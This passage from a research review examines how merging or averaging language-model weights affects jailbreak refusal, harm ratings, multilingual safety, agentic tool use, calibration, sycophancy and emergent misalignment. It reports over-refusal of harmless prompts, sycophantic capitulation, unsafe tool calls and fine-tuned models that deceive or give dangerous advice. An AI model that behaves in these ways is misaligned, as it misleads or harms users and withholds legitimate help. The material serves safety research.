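All four merges kept most of the jailbreak refusals, far more than the 44.4% that a proportional mix of the two models would give, but they lost nearly all of the ability to rate harm. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that merging can turn recognition of harm into broad refusal.

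The drop in harm ratings probably exaggerates this loss. Guessing among the four levels would be right about a quarter of the time if the levels were equally common, but the aligned model was right 0.3% of the time. This suggests that it seldom gave a rating, perhaps because it answered or refused the prompt instead. The merged models may have become less likely to give ratings while keeping some ability to recognise harmful prompts.

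They also refused jailbreaks far more often than harmless prompts. The linear average refused 81.1% of jailbreaks and 19.0% of harmless prompts, a difference of 62 points. The model trained to refuse had almost the same difference (88.0% and 26.2%). But the aligned model refused only 7.1% of harmless prompts, so some of the linear average's resistance came from over-refusal.

Whether refusal survived also depended on the amount of refusal training. The refusal dataset had about 262,000 examples and the harm-rating dataset about 9,000. In each layer, the refusal task vector was four to five times as large as the harm-rating vector. The two vectors were almost at right angles, so direct opposition between them does not explain the result.

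When the team cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, the refusal model on its own refused 77.0% of jailbreaks and the linear average refused 58.8%. The DARE-TIES merge refused only 29.2%, about the same as the original aligned model. Refusal may therefore survive averaging much less well after light training than after heavy training. Harm-rating accuracy stayed low, at 20.0% or less for every method.

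This experiment used one small model and tried only equally weighted averages. The jailbreaks came from the collection that the refusal model had trained on, so the results show how well averaging preserves resistance to familiar kinds of jailbreak.

### Averaging an adversarially trained model

If the aligned model resists attacks poorly, a developer could train it to resist them, then average it with the original to recover any abilities lost in training. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, did this for attacks that disturb a model's internal activations instead of its prompt. They trained three aligned and three pre-trained models to keep giving their original answers under such disturbances. They then averaged each trained model with its original, giving the trained model the largest weight λ, up to 0.5,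 that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within five points of the original's.

Gu and colleagues give no results for the trained models before averaging, so it is impossible to calculate exactly how much robustness remained. But their figures do set a minimum. If the attack success rate is a for the original, m for the average and t for the trained model, the share of the improvement that survives averaging is

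(a − m)/(a − t)

If the training helped, this share is at least (a − m)/a, because t cannot be negative. The table shows this lower bound, calculated from the mean success rate at the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours.

| Model | λ | Original (a) | Average (m) | Minimum share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, aligned | 0.1 | 35% | 28% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, pre-trained | 0.2 | 32% | 18% | 44% |
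| Llama-3.1-8B, pre-trained | 0.2 | 40% | 19% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pre-trained | 0.3 | 42% | 23% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, aligned | 0.5 | 57% | 22% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, aligned | 0.5 | 29% | 9% | 69% |

In every row, the averaged model kept a larger share of the improvement than the trained model's share of the weights. Giving a robust model a small share of the weights may therefore provide much of its benefit. Mathematics scores fell by one to five points in five of the six models and rose in the sixth.

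The figures may be too favourable. The test attacks came from a collection that had succeeded on unmodified models, including these six. Some may have stopped working just because the weights had changed, as existing jailbreaks did when Peng and colleagues changed a model's weights at random.

The team also tested the averages on plain requests. Averaging lowered the aligned Qwen's rate on HEx-PHI from 62.8% to 15.7%, but the aligned Llama-3.1's only from 37.1% to 33.4%. The starting rates are surprisingly high. Farn and colleagues measured 9.1% for the same aligned Qwen on the same dataset, so a difference in judges or prompt format probably affects these results. Gu and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels 79% of the time.

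None of these tests used jailbreak prompts on the averaged models. Resistance to disturbed activations may help against such prompts, but the experiment does not show that it does.

### Harmful requests in other languages

Several teams have tested merged models in languages other than English. Shin and Hwang used the MultiJail prompts in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. For each language, they fine-tuned an aligned model on ordinary instructions, then merged it with a copy trained on 2,000 English safety examples. The table gives the mean percentage of unsafe answers across the four languages, as judged by Gemma 3. The last column shows the results for their own method, applied to whole layers.

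| Aligned model | Before training | Language-tuned | Safety-tuned | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE | Layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 53.9 | 24.2 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 38.0 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 51.9 | 41.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 43.8 | 38.1 |

Merging made both language-tuned models safer. The Llama merges were also safer than the original aligned Llama, but most of the Qwen merges were slightly less safe than the original aligned Qwen. The difference came from the safety-tuned copies used in the merges. English safety training reduced unsafe answers in English from 10.2% to 0.6% for Llama and from 21.9% to 1.9% for Qwen. In the other four languages, it almost halved Llama's rate but left Qwen's unchanged, so merging in Qwen's safety-tuned copy could add little safety.

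An English test would not have shown this. The measured rate of unsafe answers also depends heavily on the judge. Gemma 3 rated 55.9% of the aligned Llama's Swahili answers unsafe, while Qwen3Guard rated 14.7% of them unsafe.

An earlier study, *Mix Data or Merge Models? Optimizing for Diverse Multi-Task Learning* (2024), covered English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues merged a model trained for safety with one trained for general use, then measured the reduction in harmful answers compared with an earlier version that had not had safety training. (Yang and colleagues' paper has the same main title but is a separate study.)

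After preference training, the reduction was 39.2% for the general model and 68.2% for the safety model. Linear averaging gave 48.6%, less than the 54.7% from training one model on a mixture of both kinds of data. SLERP gave 57.8% and TIES 65.1%, although TIES also made the model less useful. Linear averaging therefore kept some of the safety model's advantage, but SLERP and TIES kept more. These figures combine all six languages, so they could hide a loss in one of them.

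*BYOL* (2026), a study of adapting models to less widely used languages, averaged the aligned Gemma 3 with versions trained on Chichewa and Māori. The averages closely matched the aligned model on tests of social bias and toxicity, but the tests were all in English. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in two-thirds of its comparisons, the rise in harmful compliance after fine-tuning was larger when the model was tested in the language it was fine-tuned on than in English. Those models were not averages, but averaging is a common way to repair such fine-tunes, which is a reason to test averages in the new language too.

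All of these studies merge aligned models with each other or with their fine-tunes, and test them with fixed prompts. No published study appears to test whether averaging with a pre-trained base weakens refusal more in other languages than in English, or to try adaptive attacks on averaged models in those languages.

### Agentic tasks

For agents, a refusal in words may not be enough. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five ordinary aligned models with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They posed each request once in chat and twice with tools available for tasks such as placing trades or retrieving patient records. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke a fixed rule, for example by requesting protected data.

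Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat (75% and 76%), but with tools, Qwen made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused and Llama on 23%. As in SkillSafe-Bench, two models with nearly the same score on an ordinary refusal test behaved very differently in another setting. The requests in the tool setting also asked for specific tools by name, so the change in wording may explain part of the difference between chat and tool use.

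Gupta and colleagues also found that activity along the refusal direction was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and that weaker activity was associated with unsafe calls in all five. If refusals are already weak when a model uses tools, averaging with a pre-trained base could remove them sooner than it removes refusals in chat. Restoring activity along the refusal direction to its level in chat prevented only some unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. A repair that preserves the refusal direction may therefore not be enough for agents.

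Nobody appears to have tested whether averaging changes how often agents refuse. Researchers merge agents mainly to combine their skills. Yuan, Shi and colleagues report in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* that standard merging methods work poorly on agents trained by reinforcement learning, because these agents' task vectors are sparse and differ widely between tasks. This matters for safety because nearly all the results on averaging and refusal come from models fine-tuned on example answers, and may not apply to these agents.

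The most natural experiment would start from *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), which found that training models on harmless agentic tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful ones. Averaging those models with the aligned models they were fine-tuned from would test whether Farn and colleagues' repair works when a model has to refuse harmful actions. *AgentHarm*, which has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, would be a suitable measure. It scores both whether an agent refuses and whether a jailbroken agent can still complete the task, so a merged model that was merely damaged would not be mistaken for a safe one.

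## Whether honesty changes in the same way as refusal

Alignment training teaches a model to refuse, but a pre-trained base model often already has one part of honesty, which is assigning its answers probabilities that match how often they are right. Alignment training tends to make the model overconfident. Averaging the aligned model with its base could therefore correct its overconfidence while weakening its refusals. Whether averaging also makes a model more truthful, less sycophantic or less deceptive is a separate question that researchers have tested much less.

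### Confidence between the base and the aligned model

Hu and colleagues' safety tests were hard to interpret, but their calibration results are clearer. They measure expected calibration error, the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers.

On MMLU-Pro, the pre-trained Gemma-3-12B (λ = 0) answered 42.4% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.024. The aligned model (λ = 1) answered 39.8% correctly, with an error of 0.533. The model made by averaging their weights equally answered 44.1% correctly, with an error of 0.265.

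We can also use these figures to estimate roughly how confident each model was. The gap between a model's mean confidence and its overall accuracy can't exceed its calibration error, and equals it if the model is overconfident in every bin. The base model's mean confidence was therefore between 40% and 45%. If the other two models were overconfident in every bin, mean confidence was about 93% for the aligned model and about 71% for the averaged model. The averaged model was still much too confident, though far less so than the aligned model.

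Averaging improved both accuracy and calibration. A proportional mix of the two original models would have an accuracy of 41.1% and a calibration error of 0.279. The averaged model was three percentage points more accurate than this mix but only slightly better calibrated. For this model, giving the base half the weight in the average removed about half of the added calibration error.

Other models recovered faster. The table gives calibration errors on MMLU-Pro, using SLERP for the averages.

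| Model | Pre-trained base | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.024 | 0.272 | 0.527 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.024 | 0.265 | 0.430 | 0.533 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.037 | 0.219 | 0.341 | 0.478 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.044 | 0.122 | 0.267 | 0.469 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.063 | 0.148 | 0.277 | 0.451 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.191 |

Neither model regained most of the base's calibration through averaging without a large loss of instruction following. At λ = 0.9, which puts a tenth of the weight on the base, averaging removed nearly all of the calibration error that training had added to Llama, but also almost half of its instruction-following score. Gemma-3-12B kept its instruction following at λ = 0.9 but recovered only a fifth of its lost calibration. At λ = 0.5, it recovered more but followed instructions much less well.

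### Why averaging reduces overconfidence

Hu and colleagues trace the error to inflated confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, alignment raised the Gemma models' mean confidence from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions and also found that the tuned versions were more confident and worse calibrated, with similar accuracy.

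To explain why averaging helps, Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training moves a model into a narrow, "sharp" region of low loss, where its predictions become extreme. Averaging would move it back towards the broader region around the base model. They also compare weight averaging to Bayesian model averaging, which combines the predictions of many plausible models. They offer this as an interpretation and acknowledge having no formal theory of why some averages are more accurate than both original models.

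As with the ToxiGen scores, part of the change could come from the chat template, if Hu and colleagues used it only for the official aligned models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised calibration error by about 13 points out of 100 across six pairs of models, and adding the template raised it by nearly 3 more. A template effect of that size would not explain most of the sudden improvement at λ = 0.9.

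Alignment does not always damage calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on identifying what a user's message is asking for. The instruction-tuned model was worse calibrated than its base in five pairs and better calibrated in three. Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.066 after instruction tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it rose from 0.063 to 0.451 on MMLU-Pro. The intent study approximated confidence from free text, which may explain some of the disagreement. But if the aligned model is better calibrated on a given task, moving its weights towards the base model's could make its calibration worse.

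A developer who only wants better confidence estimates may not need to change the weights. Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. If one of two answers scores 4 higher than the other, the model gives it a probability of 98%. Dividing the scores by 2 reduces this to 88% and leaves the preferred answer unchanged. Hu and colleagues object that this method needs labelled examples for each task and can't improve accuracy, but they report no direct comparison. Its advantage for safety is that a developer can apply it only when measuring confidence, which leaves every refusal unchanged.

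The aligned model may also still contain the information it needs to judge its confidence accurately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction associated with confidence from the activations of base models. In all three model families tested, adding this direction to the activations of the aligned versions changed the confidence they stated in words. Overconfidence may therefore come partly from a failure to use this information when writing an answer, and steering could correct that failure without averaging.

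### Well-calibrated models can still be wrong or lie

The pre-trained Gemma-3-1B answered 11.2% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, barely better than guessing among ten options, but its calibration error was only 0.07. The aligned Gemma-3-27B answered 47.8% correctly and had a calibration error of 0.48. The small model's probabilities were therefore much more accurate, even though it answered far fewer questions correctly.

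A well-calibrated model may still lie when lying is rewarded, so the calibration results cannot show whether averaging changes honesty. Hu and colleagues read probabilities from exam-style questions and did not test truthfulness, sycophancy or deception. No published work appears to measure these behaviours, or hallucination, in averages of an aligned model and its pre-trained base.

The most relevant measurements come from other kinds of averaging, and they conflict. Kim and colleagues' moving average raised Llama-2's TruthfulQA score after fine-tuning, although gentler training may explain the gain better than averaging. Yang and colleagues, who count avoiding invented facts as honesty, report that merging balanced honesty well with helpfulness and harmlessness. All the models they merged had alignment training, so their result does not show how averaging in a pre-trained base model would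 affect honesty.

In *MergeHEIR*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that merging increased hallucination. They combined four versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Each version had been fine-tuned for a different skill, such as reading charts or solving geometry problems. They tried eight merging methods on models of two sizes, and every merged model hallucinated more often than the specialists' average. The mean rate rose from 33.5% to 54.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 20.8% to 25.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

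The specialists all used the same unchanged image encoder, so the merged models received the same visual information. Li and colleagues suggest that merging disrupted how later parts of the network used it. Alternatively, the merged models may have written longer descriptions, which gave them more chances to mention something absent from the image. Either way, the merged models kept their skills but became less accurate about the image. Further training against hallucination cut one merged 3-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate from 59.2% to 20.9%, while its mean score on the specialist tasks stayed at about 61%.

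These results give reason for caution about merging specialist models. They do not show that averaging with a pre-trained base model causes hallucination, because none of the merges included one.

Deception would be harder to measure in an averaged model. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026), which edits one model's weights instead of averaging two, uses 537 test items that instruct the model to deceive a user about a fact. It counts a reply as a lie if it contradicts the answer the unedited model gives when asked plainly. This works when an edit doesn't change what the model knows, but averaging can. Researchers would have to establish each averaged model's beliefs separately, or they could mistake a changed belief for a lie.

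An averaged model might also score as more honest simply because it is worse at following orders, including orders to lie. The same test includes 263 items that order the model to be honest, which help to detect damage. These items would not fully rule out this explanation, because a model that ignored all orders and answered plainly would pass both parts of the test.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model changes its answers to suit the user. Researchers often blame preference training, since people tend to reward agreement. Two large studies of models at different stages of training suggest that the effect of averaging with the pre-trained base is harder to predict than if preference training were the only cause, in which case averaging should reduce sycophancy.

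In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguished deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", from capitulation, in which a model drops its own answer after the user objects. They tested 13 models from five training lineages on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Every pre-trained base model showed deference, and deferred more to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source. Capitulation to a plain objection was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained model.

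Their measure of deference shows why averaging could have mixed effects. For a question that the model gets right, let g be the amount by which the log-probability of the correct answer exceeds that of a chosen wrong one. A user's claim that the wrong answer is right reduces this gap by an amount called the push. The model can switch to the wrong answer only if

push ≥ g

Alignment training usually increases the gap g. Suppose the gap is 6 in the aligned model and 2 in the base model, and the claim pushes both towards the wrong answer by 3. The base model switches to the wrong answer and the aligned model does not. If the gap changed linearly with λ, it would be 4 at λ = 0.5, so the averaged model would keep the right answer, but only 2.8 at λ = 0.2, so it would switch.

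Averaging could thus make a model less overconfident and, for the same reason, easier to sway with a claim in the prompt. It could also make the model less likely to give up its answer after an objection, because the base model seldom does. Nobody seems to have tested these possibilities, and the calibration scores do not show which effect would be larger.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, disagree with Yao and colleagues about where capitulation comes from. They followed 30 training lineages through 741 checkpoints. In their test, they write the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, and a user then challenges it. They subtract the rate at which the model changes the verdict after a neutral remark from the rate after a challenge, since many models change it without any pressure.

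In most lineages, both deference and capitulation appeared before post-training. Post-training then raised or lowered capitulation to a stated opinion by a median of 11 percentage points. The disagreement may come partly from the tests, because Yao and colleagues challenged the model's own answer, which it may be less likely to abandon than a verdict someone else wrote.

Some modern pre-trained models have already been trained on examples of instructions and answers. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after such data was introduced in the later part of pre-training. Averaging an aligned model with such a base model might not reduce capitulation, and could increase it if post-training had lowered it.

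Models with the same overall sycophancy rate may also give in to pressure on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions finished models would give in on from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for how each checkpoint behaved without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, using the checkpoint from its own preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a related model trained from the same base removed only 19%. An averaged model could therefore match the aligned model's sycophancy rate but give in on different questions.

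Evidence from model internals is more favourable to averaging. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked for the attention heads (separate units within each attention layer) that make Llama-3.1-8B agree with a user's opinion. Most of the important heads were already active in the base model. Instruction tuning more than doubled the mean effect of the ten strongest early heads, from 0.051 to 0.116. Undoing part of that training might therefore weaken this tendency to agree, but would probably not remove it.

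Noël found in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* that sycophancy can also change smoothly with the weights. In ten of eleven open models, shrinking the strongest direction in one MLP weight matrix steadily reduced how often the model chose the user's wrong answer. Averaging changes every layer at once and might not shrink that direction, so this result does not predict how averaging would affect sycophancy.

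### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can cause broad dishonesty. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after learning to write insecure code, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and found that deception rose most, by 23.1 percentage points. Untruthful answers on TruthfulQA rose by 19.5 points.

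Refusal tests may miss this change. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but they saw no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, which tests responses to harmful requests.

If a developer averages such a model with the aligned model it came from, the broad misconduct might disappear while the narrow trained behaviour remains. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested something close to this. They used aligned Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B models with adapters, sets of low-rank weight changes, that had learned to give bad medical or risky financial advice. Let θ_A be the aligned model's weights, D the harmful adapter, E a second adapter and s the harmful adapter's share. The merged model is

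θ_A + sD + (1 − s)E

If E is zero, this is plain averaging with the aligned model. In most of the experiments, E was either an adapter for a harmless task, scaled to the same size as D, or a set of random changes of that size.

The table gives the percentage of broad misconduct that remained after averaging. When the partner model was harmless, the percentage is relative to the original misaligned model. When the partner was a second misaligned model, trained on a different subject, the percentage is relative to a proportional mix of the two.

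| Model and partner | s = 0.9 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 | 95 |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 92 |

After averaging, broad misconduct almost vanished when only one adapter had shown it, but survived when both had. This fits Ramé and colleagues' argument that averaging preserves features the models share and weakens those that only one has. Averaging several models trained on bad data will therefore not necessarily produce a safe model, even if the data covered different subjects.

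Merging removed less of the narrow behaviour than of the general misconduct. At s = 0.6, the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept 37% of its misconduct on medical questions but only 10% on general ones. Across the four misaligned models and seven mixing levels, significantly more of the narrow behaviour remained in 22 of 28 comparisons, and significantly less in none. A developer who tested the merged model only on general questions might therefore conclude that it was safe when it still gave dangerous medical advice.

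Zhou and Rodolà attribute the difference to redundancy. When they kept a random half of the entries in Qwen's harmful adapter, with no second adapter, 7% of the narrow misconduct survived but only 1% of the broad misconduct did. When they kept the largest half instead, 94% of the narrow and 88% of the broad misconduct survived. Both behaviours therefore depend mostly on the large weight changes, but the narrow one seems to survive losing some of them better.

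This is the closest available test of averaging with the original aligned model, but it is indirect. Adding a second adapter shrinks D but also moves the weights in a new direction, so it may remove misconduct faster than plain averaging would. Zhou and Rodolà state that just scaling down the harmful adapter had a similar effect, but give no figures. They tested only adapters, and acknowledge that averaging all of a model's weights might work differently.

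A strongly aligned merge partner may remove more of the misconduct. Merging in an information-retrieval adapter at its natural size, with a 10% share, removed both the broad and the narrow misconduct. That result depended on the adapter, since one trained on mathematics again removed the broad misconduct before the narrow.

Changing the training can have a similar drawback to averaging. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs reduced broad misconduct, but also reduced how well the model learned the narrow task. Schreiber and Goldstein had more success by stopping training early. In five of the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the task learning. Broad misconduct appeared late in those runs, which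 is consistent with the finding that it disappears first when a developer shrinks the weight change.

### How stable the phenomenon is

Narrow training does not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and only two of the models became consistently misaligned, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Smaller models do become misaligned when trained on other data, including the financial and medical advice that Zhou and Rodolà used.

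Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misconduct usually grew as training fitted the model more closely to the narrow data. They also found that the harmlessness scores of misaligned models and their pre-trained bases had correlations of only about 0.3 across questions. This is evidence against the idea that emergent misalignment simply returns a model to its pre-trained state, so it gives little reason to expect the same misconduct from averaging an aligned model with its base.

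In July 2026, Rao and colleagues raised doubts about how quickly misalignment can be reversed. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and the model then resisted the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and more risky training could misalign the model again.

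They also failed to reproduce a sudden change in the adapter weights that earlier researchers had linked to the start of misalignment. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, but do not claim it is absent. Their evidence comes mainly from one model and one kind of advice, scored on eight questions.

Rao and colleagues realigned their model with more training, whereas averaging uses no new examples. A difference in length between safe and risky training answers therefore cannot explain why misconduct fell when Zhou and Rodolà diluted an adapter. That difference could still have affected how the misaligned model behaved before dilution, and a model whose misconduct depends on such details may respond differently to averaging.
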